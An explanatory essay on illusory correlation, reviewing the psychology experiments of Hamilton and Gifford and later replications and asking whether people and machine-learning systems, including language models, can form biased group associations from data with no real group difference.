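# Can learning systems form biased associations from unbiased data?

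## What counts as unbiased data, and what as a biased association?

An illusory correlation is a link that someone perceives between two variables but that is absent from the evidence they were shown. Loren Chapman coined the term in 1967, and in 1976 David Hamilton and Robert Gifford used it to explain how people could come to think worse of a small group that behaves no worse than a large one. A similar problem arises in machine learning, where programs adjust themselves to examples. When a program treats women or Black applicants worse, engineers usually look for the fault in the examples. Whether a program could learn to do the same from faultless examples is a separate question, and people disagree about it partly because they use "biased" and "unbiased" to mean different things.

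Hamilton and Gifford's participants read about two groups whose behaviour divided up like this:

| | Good acts | Bad acts | Total | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 8 | 26 | 69% |
| Group B | 9 | 4 | 13 | 69% |

Group A has twice as many good acts and twice as many bad acts as group B. Someone who counts only the bad acts, eight to four, could conclude that A is worse, or that A is better by counting only the good ones. Comparing rates shows whether knowing a person's group helps to predict how the person will behave. An association is the difference between the two groups' rates, P(attribute given group A) minus P(attribute given group B), where P stands for probability. For good acts in the table, it is 18/26 − 9/13, which is zero.

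The same subtraction applies to a learner's beliefs. If a reader of the table guesses that 70% of A's acts are good and 55% of B's, that reader holds a false association of 15 percentage points. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave language models statements about two animal communities in the same numbers, 18, 8, 9 and 4. They defined the false part of an association as the perceived strength of a relation minus the strength that the evidence supports. Perceived strength is hard to observe directly, so they asked for a choice of teammate from one community or the other and treated an even split as neutral. This proxy is imperfect, since a chooser might favour the larger community because more is known about it.

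In this setting, "majority" and "minority" refer only to the number of examples. Women are a minority group in English Wikipedia, where "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023, *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*).

### What "unbiased data" can mean

When we ask whether a learner has introduced a bias, we count data as unbiased if the attribute is equally common in every group. The table meets this definition even though its groups differ in size. Some researchers would still call it biased. Valentini and colleagues treat a gap in how often texts mention men and women as a type of bias, but they distinguish it from the contexts in which the mentions occur, because counting words is enough to measure it.

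The distinction matters in practice. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives an invented example in which an engineer notices that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She collects more pictures of women until the numbers match, and the detector improves. A co-worker tries the same remedy on a program that rates women as less suitable for jobs, but it doesn't help. The smile detector had been trained on too few pictures of women, whereas the job program had learned from human ratings that already rated women lower, so adding ratings from the same source repeated the difference.

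A stricter standard requires equal rates and equal sizes, for example 26 acts from each group, 18 good and 8 bad. Balanced data also make the labels equally common within each group, so each would have 13 good acts and 13 bad ones. If a learner still forms an association, a difference in the amount of evidence cannot be the cause.

Randomly shuffling text gives another kind of unbiased data. Valentini and colleagues shuffled the roughly 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia, which kept each word's frequency but removed its context, so "she" no longer appeared systematically near particular words. However, shuffling removes associations only on average. If the 39 acts in the table are randomly reassigned, 26 to A and 13 to B, the two rates are exactly equal only about 29% of the time. Valentini and colleagues averaged their results over five shuffled copies, which helps reduce these chance associations.

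Finally, people call data unbiased when they record the world accurately, whatever the world is like. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and a representative set of photographs of chief executives would have shown almost only men. Suresh and Guttag call the resulting problem historical bias, which arises even when measurement and sampling are perfect. One can object to a search engine that reproduces the 5%, and Google did change its image results to show more women. But a model that links chief executives with men has learned an association that is already in its data, so this kind of data lies outside the question. Claims of accuracy also deserve some suspicion. Stinson (2025) observes in *Fuck the Algorithm* that a complete file of everyone convicted of a crime can still give a skewed picture of who commits crimes, because police and judges do not choose at random whom to stop,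 suspect and believe.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" is just as ambiguous when applied to the learner. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in a footnote to *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that disciplines define it differently, and they adopt the social psychologists' usage, in which bias means a stereotyped association. This is social bias, which in ordinary speech also includes the unequal treatment that follows from stereotypes.

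Statistical bias is systematic error. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the degree to which a method gives a skewed picture of the true phenomenon, as when an opinion survey reaches people only at work and so misses the unemployed. Statisticians contrast bias with variance, the random scatter of estimates from one sample to the next. The two trade off, so when examples are few or noisy, a method that accepts some bias can reduce variance enough to lower its total error. The standard example is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate towards a starting value, and pulls harder when there are fewer examples.

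Inductive bias is the least familiar of the three. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, cite Mitchell's 1980 definition of it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Every learner needs such a basis, because any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules give different predictions for unseen cases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the example of points on a straight line, which also fit infinitely many wiggly curves. A method that penalizes wiggles will choose the line, although the data alone do not require that choice.

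The preference can also lead to errors. Suppose every dog in a set of training pictures stands on grass and no cat does. Grass separates dogs from cats just as well as the animal's shape does, and a learner that picks up textures more easily than shapes may learn to rely on grass. Grass is a spurious feature here because it predicts the label in the training set but has no bearing on the task.

Any of these biases can occur without the others. As Waters and Honenberger note, a hospital that gives more care to patients at higher risk treats groups unequally without making an error. A weather forecast that is always two degrees too warm is wrong but treats no one unequally. A false association about groups of people is a statistical error with social content. The remaining question is whether an inductive bias, or something else in the learner, can produce such an association when the data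 contain none.

### How programs learn

A classifier is a program that assigns labels to inputs, such as "smiling" or "not smiling" to a photograph, or "suitable" or "unsuitable" to an application. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long formulas with many adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are more or less random, and so are the answers. A loss function measures how far the answers are from the correct labels. Gradient descent then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would lower the loss, adjusts every weight accordingly, and repeats this many thousands of times. The output is usually a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold that determines whether, say, 0.69 counts as a yes.

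Large networks can often fit their training data perfectly in many different ways, and gradient descent favours some of these solutions over others. From a suitable starting point, it tends towards those with small weights overall or outputs that change smoothly with the input. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) calls this inductive bias implicit because nobody designed the procedure to have it, and distinguishes it from deliberate regularisation, which gives up some fit to the data to get a simpler rule.

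Programs that handle text represent each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and training gives similar embeddings to words that are used in similar ways. Researchers measure associations between words by comparing their embeddings. Valentini and colleagues compute a word's average similarity to eight female words, such as "she" and "daughter", and subtract its average similarity to eight male words. A positive result counts as female bias. This score is a stand-in for a difference between probabilities, and it could in principle reflect something else. As a check, they also compute log(P(word given female context) / P(word given male context)) directly from counts in the text, which is zero exactly when the association is zero.

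A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns to predict the next word of a text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights by gradient descent on an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of data, often people's judgements of the model's answers. Developers use it to suppress racist and sexist output, among other things. In prompting, a user supplies text and the model continues it, with no change to the weights. Any use the model makes of information in that text is called in-context learning.

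Data enter a language model at several points, so anyone who claims that "the data" were unbiased has to specify which data. A prompt containing only the table above is unbiased, but the model that processes it has already learned from its pretraining data. This is a good reason to experiment with animal communities called A and B rather than real ethnic groups.

### What should happen with unbiased data

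A simple counting learner draws acts at random from each group and uses the share of good ones as its estimate of the group's rate. If both groups have the same true rate p, the gap between the two estimates averages zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)), where m and n are the numbers of acts drawn from the two groups. With p at 0.69 and samples of 26 and 13, the typical gap is large, about 16 percentage points. With samples a hundred times larger, it is 1.6 points. As both samples grow, it shrinks to zero, and the learner correctly ends with no association.

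Learners that choose among complicated rules come with a looser guarantee of the same type. Wilson restates a standard theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + Δ√((log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

Here n is the number of independent examples, Δ is the range the error can take, and P is the weight the rule had before any data. A learner's starting preferences appear only in log(1/P). For a given rule, that term stays fixed as n grows in the denominator, so enough examples will make its effect negligible.

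The theorem concerns error averaged over all examples, though, and an average can hide a high error rate in a small group. If group B supplies 5% of the examples, a model could be wrong about every member of B and still be right 95% of the time overall. Suresh and Guttag similarly argue that even a faithful sample of a population will probably give a less reliable model for a group that makes up 5% of it. The baseline therefore needs plenty of examples from each group, which a large total does not guarantee.

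A learner can still form a false association from unbiased data because of small samples, starting assumptions or unfinished training. It can also do so when it turns proportions in the data into all-or-nothing decisions, when one group is harder to learn about than the other, or when it influences which data it receives. The counting learner avoids all six problems if it has large samples from both groups, but real learners, human or artificial, seldom do.

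### The mirror view

According to Stinson, many AI researchers believe that a model adds no bias of its own. In June 2020, after an image-sharpening program turned a blurred picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, commented, "ML systems are biased when data is biased." Abeba Birhane's entry on algorithmic bias in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists this view among the field's "perpetual myths", under the slogan "bias in, bias out". *The Mirror Problem* (Ziekenoppasser-Powell, 2026) still holds that the biases of language models are human ones, "faithfully reproduced from training data", and there is good evidence that models do mirror much of what they learn from.

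LeCun's example doesn't quite fit the principle. By his account, the training pictures showed *mainly* white people, but the program made *everyone* look white. A program that only reproduced the proportions in its training data would produce mostly white faces. If his account is accurate, something between the data and the output increased the skew. Researchers call it bias amplification when a model's predictions show a stronger association than its training data do.

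Several papers reject the mirror view. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"*, calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that persists despite clear evidence against it. *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) states that predictions may be biased even when the data are not. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful biases follow inevitably from how such models are designed.

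But the examples offered on this side often show something other than a false association. Stinson cites an artificial data set with a large, spread-out group and a small one some distance away. The k-means algorithm, which summarises data by placing a chosen number of centres as close as possible to the points, puts both centres inside the large group. Its objective therefore leads it to represent the small group badly. But the example contains no attribute that the algorithm could wrongly associate with either group. Unequal accuracy is a real problem, and it shows that data are not the only possible cause of harm, but it doesn't show that a learner can come to link a group with a trait when the data give no reason to.

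Testing the mirror view requires training a learner on data with equal rates and measuring the association afterwards. One non-zero result would prove little, because chance differences are large in small samples. The association would have to point the same way across fresh samples and repeated training runs, and the experimenter would have to rule out earlier training and the measuring method as its source. If the association then faded as the learner saw more examples of both groups, the mirror view would need only a small amendment about scarce data, but if it persisted however many examples were added, it would refute the view.

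## Do people form stereotypes from information that contains no group difference?

Psychologists have run this kind of test on people for half a century. The earliest illusory correlations they studied came from beliefs people already held. For example, many people firmly connect the full moon with strange behaviour, and rainy weather with joint pain, although the evidence shows no relation (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2021, *Illusory Correlation*).

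In Chapman's 1967 experiment, people saw pairs of randomly matched words and overestimated how often some pairs had appeared. Bowling Green State University's *Annotated Bibliography* (2003) describes two kinds of overestimated pair: words with related meanings, and words that stood out because of their length.

Related meanings also misled professionals. Clinical psychologists of the time asked patients to draw a person and inferred symptoms from the drawing. Loren and Jean Chapman showed 108 students 45 drawings labelled with symptoms, arranged so that no feature of the drawings was correlated with any symptom. The students reported the same connections that clinicians did. Neither three days of looking at the drawings nor a $20 prize for accuracy eliminated the error. When the Chapmans made the expected combinations rarer than the others, the belief weakened but persisted. Another 44 students,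 who had seen no drawings, also named these connections, so people evidently held the association before the experiment.

Prior belief can't explain why people associate the long words, because nobody starts out believing that long words go together. If things seem to belong together just because they stand out, then people might form a new association from unbiased data.

### The two experiments of 1976

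Hamilton and Gifford applied this idea to social groups. In *Stereotyping and prejudice*, McGarty describes their work as part of a shift in the 1970s, when social psychologists, who had mostly studied influence, attitude change and group dynamics, turned to mental processes. Hamilton and Gifford reasoned that people rarely meet members of a small group and rarely see bad behaviour, so a bad act by a member of a small group stands out for both reasons.

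Their participants read one statement for each of the 39 acts tabulated earlier. Members of group A performed two-thirds of the acts. The groups had letters for names so that participants would have no prior opinion of them. The sample was small, but teaching guides disagree about its exact size. Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Stereotypes* gives 40 undergraduates, 20 men and 20 women, while InThinking's *Hamilton and Gifford (1976)* gives 70.

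Participants then completed three tasks. They rated each group on a list of traits, recalled which group had performed each act, and estimated how many of each group's acts had been bad. Sherman, Kruschke and colleagues, in *Attentional Processes in Stereotype Formation*, summarise the pattern that this design produces. People rate A more favourably, attribute some of A's bad acts to B, and often overestimate how many of B's acts were bad. McIntyre, in an analysis written for students, gives rounded figures for what the 1976 participants perceived:

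| | Good acts shown | Good acts perceived | Bad acts shown | Bad acts perceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 18 | 17 | 8 | 6 |
| Group B | 9 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The participants attributed the good acts almost correctly, but they attributed half of the bad acts to B, which had committed only a third of them. By their attributions, 74% of A's acts were good (17 of 23), compared with 63% of B's (10 of 16). This gap of about 11 percentage points is a false association.

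Psychologists usually report a related number, the phi coefficient, which measures correlation in a two-by-two table and runs from −1 to 1. If a and b are A's good and bad acts, and c and d are B's, then

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For the acts shown, φ is exactly zero. For the acts perceived, it is 42/345, or about 0.12.

This result alone doesn't show that rarity is responsible. People tend to like what they have encountered often, and participants had encountered A twice as often as B. Participants might also distrust small groups, or give bad acts special weight. All three explanations predict that participants will favor A whatever the mix of good and bad acts.

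In their second experiment, Hamilton and Gifford therefore made good acts the rare ones in both groups. Participants overestimated the share of good acts in the smaller group and favoured it. Familiarity and distrust can't explain this result, but an explanation based on rarity predicts it, because participants would again associate the rarer kind of act with the smaller group. Sherman and colleagues attribute the effect to bad acts being rare in the first experiment, not to their being bad.

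### How large and how reliable the effect is

In a 1990 meta-analysis, Brian Mullen and Craig Johnson statistically pooled the results of the existing experiments and found a highly significant effect of moderate strength. The effect was stronger when the rare acts were bad and when participants had more to remember. In 1993 they pooled 12 comparisons from seven papers, and all 12 pointed in the expected direction. In most of the individual experiments for which BGSU gives a figure, φ was between 0.1 and 0.25 under standard conditions.

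Some of that may be an artefact of measurement. Alexander Haslam and Craig McGarty warned in 1994 that researchers had been excluding participants who assigned more acts to the smaller group than to the larger. In their own large experiment, correcting for this and two other problems reduced φ from about 0.25 to about 0.20.

The effect also grows as a group gets smaller, as expected if rarity matters. *Illusory correlation, group size and memory* describes an experiment in which 75 people read about four groups of different sizes, all with the same ratio of good to bad acts. The bias increased steadily from the largest group to the smallest.

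The most demanding replication is *Illusory-Correlation Effects on Implicit and Explicit Evaluation*, by Van Dessel, Ratliff and colleagues. They ran four online experiments, each with well over a thousand people, and preregistered them, recording their sample sizes and analyses before collecting data. Participants read 24 statements about one invented group and 12 about another. The statements described acts such as a "Niffian" failing to offer his guests a drink or a "Laapian" sending his mother flowers. For half the participants, two-thirds of each group's acts were good, and for the other half, two-thirds were bad.

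The table gives the effect on trait ratings as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. One average comes from people for whom Niffians were the larger group, and the other from people for whom Laapians were the larger group.

| Experiment | Good acts common: preference for larger group | Bad acts common: preference for smaller group |
|---|---|---|
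| 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.10 (not significant) |

Both of Hamilton and Gifford's results therefore reappear in the ratings, though the reversal is weaker and was statistically significant only twice. This difference in strength would arise if people also liked the more familiar group slightly more.

The effects are small. When good acts were common, the average preference for the larger group was between 0.1 and 0.2 points on an eight-point scale. Participants also liked Laapians better than Niffians by about 0.1 points regardless of which group was larger, so the sound of a made-up name affected ratings almost as much as group size did.

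Other parts of the 1976 result did not replicate. When good acts were common, none of the four experiments found that participants thought the smaller group had behaved worse. In the first two, participants' estimates implied that a lower share of the larger group's acts were good, but they had been asked for counts, and some may have forgotten that the groups' totals differed. In the last two, participants were asked for percentages, and the estimates for the two groups did not differ significantly. The estimates followed Hamilton and Gifford's pattern only when bad acts were common, with a higher share of good acts for the smaller group.

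Van Dessel and colleagues also looked for the effect in quick, less deliberate responses. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words and names as fast as they can, and they tend to be faster when two things they associate share a key. Participants preferred the larger group whether most of its acts had been good or bad, which suggests that the preference came from familiarity rather than an illusory correlation. Two other rapid tasks also showed no illusory correlation, but their reliability was so poor (0.18 and −0.06, where 1 is perfect) that these null results are weak evidence.

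The best-supported finding is that people slightly prefer one group when asked for their opinion of the groups. It is less certain that they form false beliefs about the numbers.

### What happens as people see more

In two online experiments with invented groups, participants showed no false association (illusory correlation) at first. One appeared as they saw more of both groups, then disappeared with further experience.

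The early part of this curve fits a 1999 finding by Woo Young Chun and Hoon Lee, summarised by BGSU, that participants formed an illusory correlation from 36 statements but not from nine with the same proportions. The match is imperfect, since a second experiment with nine statements produced a φ of 0.15 on one measure.

Other researchers find that the effect lasts. In *Pseudocontingencies*, Kutzner (2009) reports that it persisted in people's attitudes to groups after extended observation. It also persisted when people learned from the results of their own responses, even once their learning had levelled off. In *A robust classic*, Kutzner, Vogel and colleagues (2011) likewise argue that long experience does not remove it. *Persistence of Causal Illusions After Extensive Training* (Barberia, Vadillo and Rodríguez-Ferreiro, 2019) compared 48 trials with 288 in a related task. People still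 believed in the supposed cause after the longer training, although it had no correlation with the outcome.

In *Illusory correlations on the long run*, Weigl describes earlier results as conflicting. Some researchers still found the effect after 360 trials, while others found that it could be gone after 90. Weigl then ran a test with 1,500 trials. Each trial paired one of two symbols, shown in a ratio of 2 to 1, with one of two tones, played in a ratio of 4 to 1. The symbols and tones were uncorrelated, so the rare tone came 200 times with the common symbol and 100 times with the rare one. Participants still overestimated how often the rare tone came with the rare symbol, relative to how often it came with the common one.

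Nobody has convincingly explained why the effect fades in some experiments and not in others. A shortage of examples can't easily explain Weigl's result, but that experiment used symbols and tones rather than people, and 1,500 of them may be more than anyone can keep track of. Kutzner's attitude ratings are closer to stereotypes. More unbiased evidence sometimes corrects the error, but given these results, it would be unwise to assume that it will.

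### When the effect weakens

Whether people form an illusory correlation can depend on how the same counts are presented. In 1985 Hamilton and two colleagues gave some participants the 39 statements one at a time and others a summary table. BGSU reports that only the first group formed an illusory correlation. People who see all four counts at once have little trouble comparing the rates, so the error depends on having to tally the statements in memory.

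People can judge groups unfairly even when they see the totals in a table. When Chun and Lee showed each participant the totals for only one group, those who saw the larger group gave better ratings than those who saw the smaller one.

The bias also depends on what people are trying to do while they read. In 1986, John Pryor told some participants to memorise the information and others to form an impression of the groups. Frequency estimates gave a φ of 0.20 for the memorisers and a non-significant 0.05 for those forming impressions. Van Dessel and colleagues told their participants to do both, which may be one reason they found such a small effect. Mood matters too. Hamilton, Steven Stroessner and Diane Mackie found the usual bias in people in a neutral mood but not in people they had put in a good or bad mood.

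The effect also depends on whether people have any reason to tell the groups apart. Haslam, McGarty and Patricia Brown repeated the first 1976 experiment with 60 students. They kept the original group labels in half of the design, and in the other half they described the groups as samples of right-handed and left-handed people, whom the students had little reason to expect to differ in goodness. With the original labels, φ was 0.11 for recalled group membership and 0.18 for frequency estimates, both significant. With the handedness labels, φ fell to 0.06 and 0.02, and neither was significant. The drop in the first measure is too small to mean much in a sample of 60, but the drop in the second is more persuasive, and the trait ratings followed the same pattern. In another experiment, calling the groups the graduates of 1993 and 1994 had a similar effect.

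A label such as "group A" may therefore not be neutral. Someone who reads 39 statements about two groups known only as A and B, and then has to rate them, may well infer that the groups differ. On this view, the false association comes partly from the experiment's set-up and not only from how people process frequencies.

### From the laboratory to real prejudice

Sherman and colleagues see a direct parallel outside the laboratory, where minority groups and bad acts such as crimes are also rare. If the parallel holds, people could come to think worse of a minority without being hostile or being told to. A false impression might also spread to qualities other than the one that started it. In a 1988 experiment that BGSU describes, Hamilton and colleagues gave people statements about one kind of quality, such as the groups' social behaviour, and the resulting illusory correlation carried over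 to judgements of another kind, such as intellect.

But a group's rarity does not reliably predict whether people look down on it. Women are about half of the population and have been stereotyped everywhere, although they may be rare enough in a particular setting, such as an engineering firm, for the mechanism to operate. Under apartheid, Black South Africans were a large majority, and the white minority treated them as inferior. The 1976 experiments do not explain such cases. They also imply that a small group will benefit wherever good behaviour is the exception, and prejudice does not obviously work that way.

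People's own interests may also affect whether they form an illusory correlation. Mariëtte Berndsen and colleagues asked Dutch students to consider statements about a plan to teach in English at two universities. Students who opposed the plan formed an illusory correlation, while supporters did not. In a second experiment, opponents still formed one even though the researchers gave them explicit evidence against the correlation. Hamilton and Steven Sherman noted in a 1989 review that the bias can reverse when the person judging belongs to the group being judged.

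Most people also hear what others think of a group long before they meet its members. In 1980 Hamilton and Terrence Rose paired occupations with personality traits so that every trait appeared equally often with every occupation. Participants remembered the stereotypical pairings as more frequent. As with the Chapmans' drawings, unbiased evidence left an existing association in place, and a person in that position would feel that experience had confirmed it. For groups that have long faced prejudice, this effect may matter more than the slight preference people form between two unfamiliar groups.

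It is therefore difficult to trace any particular stereotype to the 1976 mechanism. McIntyre suggests that the stereotype linking Aboriginal Australians with alcoholism may partly reflect the rarity of both. Colonial history and hostile reporting could produce the same stereotype. A researcher would have to know what people had seen of both groups and what they had heard beforehand to separate these causes. Hamilton wrote in 1981 that "any actual stereotype about a social group is multiply determined".

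## Why do people see a difference that is not there?

Psychologists have proposed at least six explanations for the 1976 result. Sherman and colleagues accept that all the main ones have some experimental support and that more than one may be right. Some depend on how human attention and memory work, while others would apply to any program that learns from examples.

### Rare things stand out

Hamilton and Gifford proposed that B's bad acts stand out because both members of B and bad acts are rare, so people read about those acts more closely and remember them better. When people later judge how often B behaved badly, they overestimate because examples come to mind easily.

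Early evidence seemed to support this. In 1985 Hamilton and colleagues asked people to recall as many statements as they could, and people recalled more of the statements about B's bad acts than of any other kind. Stroessner, Hamilton and Mackie found in 1992 that people also spent the longest time reading those statements.

Guessing can also make people seem to remember B's bad acts better, because someone who already thinks badly of B will tend to guess B when they can't remember who performed a bad act. Suppose people remember who performed 40% of each group's bad acts and guess B for 60% of the rest. They will assign 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 76% of B's bad acts correctly, but only 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 64% of A's. Their memory is equally good for both groups, so the whole difference comes from guessing.

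A source-monitoring test can separate memory from guessing. Participants see the old statements mixed with new ones, pick out the old ones and say which group each came from. A statistical model then estimates how often they recognised a statement, how often they remembered its group, and which group they guessed when they couldn't remember. *New Insights Into Cognitive Processes in Pseudocontingency Inference* (Bott, 2020) reviews several such experiments. None found better memory for B's bad acts, but the false association did appear in the guesses. In an experiment by Bott and two colleagues, people who rated A more favourably were more likely to guess A when they couldn't remember which group a good act came from.

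This is strong evidence against the original explanation, at least as an account of memory. The explanation also can't apply to experiments in which B never does anything bad, yet people still came to think worse of B in several of them.

### Less information about the smaller group

Klaus Fiedler proposed in 1991 that people simply lose information. If they misremember some good acts as bad and some bad acts as good, a group with mostly good acts will seem more mixed than it is. With a chance d of misremembering any given act as its opposite, a true share p of good acts will on average look like

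(1 − 2d)p + d.

When d is 0.1, a group whose acts are 69% good appears to be 65% good. Group size does not appear in this formula, so the same amount of noise lowers both groups' apparent percentages equally. Noise can explain the perceived difference only if it distorts the smaller group more. Fiedler proposes that people learn the smaller group's proportions less well. In memory models of this kind, people judge a group by combining many faulty memories, and the errors cancel better when there are more memories to combine.

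In Eliot Smith's version, also from 1991, people's impressions follow the number of good acts minus the number of bad acts, rather than the ratio between them. That difference is 18 − 8 = 10 for A and 9 − 4 = 5 for B. McGarty and colleagues start from the same subtraction but conclude that the groups really do differ, and that people looking for a difference find this one and exaggerate it.

The best evidence for information loss comes from changing the size of the groups. Fiedler and Armbruster (1994) found that splitting each group into smaller subgroups strengthened the false association. Van Rooy and colleagues (2013) described four groups to participants. In three of them, with 24, 12 and 6 acts, two-thirds of the acts were good. The shares of good acts implied by participants' answers were 62%, 53% and 53%. The figure for the largest group was closest to the true share, as the theory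 predicts, but halving the group from 12 acts to 6 made no difference. The fourth group had only two acts, both good, yet the implied share was only 62%.

However, noise can only pull an estimate towards one half, not past it, so loss of information alone can't explain estimates on the wrong side of one half. In Hamilton and Gifford's second experiment, two-thirds of each group's acts were bad, but participants put the share at 66% for A and 45% for B, so they believed that B behaved well more often than not. Bott and two co-authors examined 49 experimental conditions from published studies and found estimates for the smaller group on the wrong side of one half in 27 of them. They included only conditions with a reliable illusory correlation, so 27 in 49 probably overstates how common such large errors are.

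### Learning about one group first

Sherman and colleagues borrowed their explanation from research on how people learn categories. In 1988 Medin and Edelson taught people to diagnose two invented diseases, one three times as common as the other. Both diseases caused one shared symptom, such as a rash, and each also had a symptom of its own. When a new patient had both of the distinctive symptoms, people tended to diagnose the rare disease, even though the common one was more likely.

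John Kruschke's attention theory attributes this to the order of learning. People see the common disease more often, so they learn it first and link it to both of its symptoms. When they come to the rare disease, they have already linked the rash to the common one, so they shift their attention to the symptom that distinguishes the two and link it very strongly to the rare disease.

The same steps would produce a stereotype. People learn about group A first, and because most of its acts are good, they come to see A as good. To tell B apart from A, they then concentrate on B's bad acts. According to the theory, this can happen without any real difference between the groups, as long as people form an impression of one before the other.

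Sherman and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with students. The first repeated the disease study with personality traits in place of symptoms. When a new person had the distinctive traits of both groups, students assigned that person to the minority group 51% of the time and to the majority group 35% of the time.

In the second experiment, 16 members of A were intelligent and 8 friendly, and 8 members of B were intelligent and 4 friendly (for half the students the traits were swapped). Because the two traits were unrelated, the experiment could test whether each group acquired its own stereotype. Students rated A higher on the common trait, 7.4 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale, and B higher on the rare one, 6.4 to 5.8. This pattern just missed statistical significance, but students showed the same pattern when they assigned individuals to groups. Hamilton and Gifford's theory explains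 only why B acquires the rare trait. The third experiment produced both the disease effect and the illusory correlation in the same students. When asked which group a new person with the rare trait belonged to, students chose the minority group 57% of the time and the majority 36%, though the majority had twice as many members with that trait.

The fourth experiment is less convincing than it looks, because the students may just have been reasoning well. The groups really differed: 24 members of A and 12 of B had the common trait, while 3 members of A and 6 of B had the rare one. Students assigned a new person with both traits to B 58% of the time, which Sherman and colleagues attribute to an especially strong link between a minority and its trait. But a third of B had the rare trait, compared with only a ninth of A. If we treat the traits as independent and apply Bayes' rule, the chance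 that such a person belongs to B is 60%.

Only the fifth experiment measured attention directly. Two behaviours appeared side by side, one showing the common trait and one the rare trait, and students pressed a button when an X appeared next to either. People respond faster to things that appear where they are already looking, so response times indicated which behaviour had their attention. For members of A, responses were faster beside the common trait (910 milliseconds against 976), and for members of B they were faster beside the rare trait (916 against 993). Attention theory predicts this pattern, but with 66 students the result was only borderline significant.

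Attention theory has the most trouble explaining the reading times in the 1992 study. People did spend longest on B's bad acts, but they also spent slightly longer on A's bad acts than on A's good ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. Sherman and colleagues reply that the statements appeared one at a time, so they did not compete for attention. They may be right, but the 1976 experiments also showed statements one at a time. If attention hardly shifts in that format, the theory explains the new experiments better than the original ones.

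### Matching common with common

Fiedler and Peter Freytag suggested in 2004 that people often rely on totals instead of keeping track of which group did which acts. Readers notice that most of the people described belong to A and that most of the acts are good, and they conclude that A and good acts go together. By the same reasoning, they link B with bad acts. Fiedler and Freytag called this a pseudocontingency, "contingency" being another word for an association. In their experiments, people inferred an association even when they had seen only the totals and never which group went with which outcome.

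The strongest support comes from cases where the totals point one way and the combinations another. Bott gives this example:

| | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| Group B | 8 | 0 | 100% |

B is clearly better. But A is the larger group and good outcomes are more common than bad ones, so a person who associates the more common group with the more common outcome will prefer A. In an experiment of this type by Thorsten Meiser and colleagues, people estimated that 57% of the larger group's outcomes were good, compared with 46% of the smaller group's. None of the explanations above predicts this. B has no bad outcomes to attract attention or stand out in memory, and for noise to explain the result, it would have to make a perfect record look poor.

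Many of these experiments make combinations harder to track by adding a third variable, such as which of two towns the people live in. The evidence for pseudocontingencies is therefore strongest where people have little chance of using a better method. Bott reports that pseudocontingencies are also stronger when working memory is limited, and weaker when people attend to the combinations.

This theory has more trouble explaining why the effect can fade with practice. *Making the illusory correlation effect appear and then disappear* (Murphy, Schmeer and colleagues, 2011) reports the two online experiments mentioned earlier, in which the false association appeared and then disappeared as people learned more. The totals are equally lopsided after short and long training, so a person who relied on them would keep making the same mistake. Perhaps people start with the totals and learn the combinations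 later, but the theory doesn't include a rule for when they should switch.

### Could the mistake be rational?

Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, argue that what all of these theories try to explain as an error may not be one. Suppose you see two members of one group and 20 of another, and none of them does anything bad. You wouldn't conclude that bad behaviour is impossible in either group, and you would be much less sure about the first. A sensible estimate of a group's true rate of bad behaviour should therefore depend on how many of its members you have seen.

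To make this exact, suppose that before seeing any acts you consider every possible rate of good behaviour, from 0 to 1, equally likely. This is a uniform prior. If k of the n acts you then see are good, Bayes' rule makes each possible rate p plausible in proportion to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The average of all the possible rates, weighted by their plausibility, is

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

Laplace derived this formula, known as the rule of succession. Costello and Watts checked it by simulation. Their program picked a true rate at random, drew a sample using that rate, and repeated this 10,000 times. When the attribute appeared once in a sample of four, the true rate averaged 0.33, higher than the sample's rate of 0.25.

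Here is the rule applied to the 1976 numbers, and to the same numbers with good and bad acts exchanged:

| | Good acts common | Bad acts common |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, estimated share good | (18 + 1)/(26 + 2) = 0.679 | (8 + 1)/(26 + 2) = 0.321 |
| Group B, estimated share good | (9 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 0.667 | (4 + 1)/(13 + 2) = 0.333 |
| Better-looking group | A | B |

The rule reproduces both of Hamilton and Gifford's findings, including the reversal, without assuming anything about memory or attention. It works by shrinkage, mixing the observed share with a starting value of one half that counts as two extra acts. Those two acts make up 7% of the total for A (2/28) and 13% for B (2/15), so both estimates move towards one half, but B's moves further. B therefore looks worse than A when good acts are common and better when bad acts are common.

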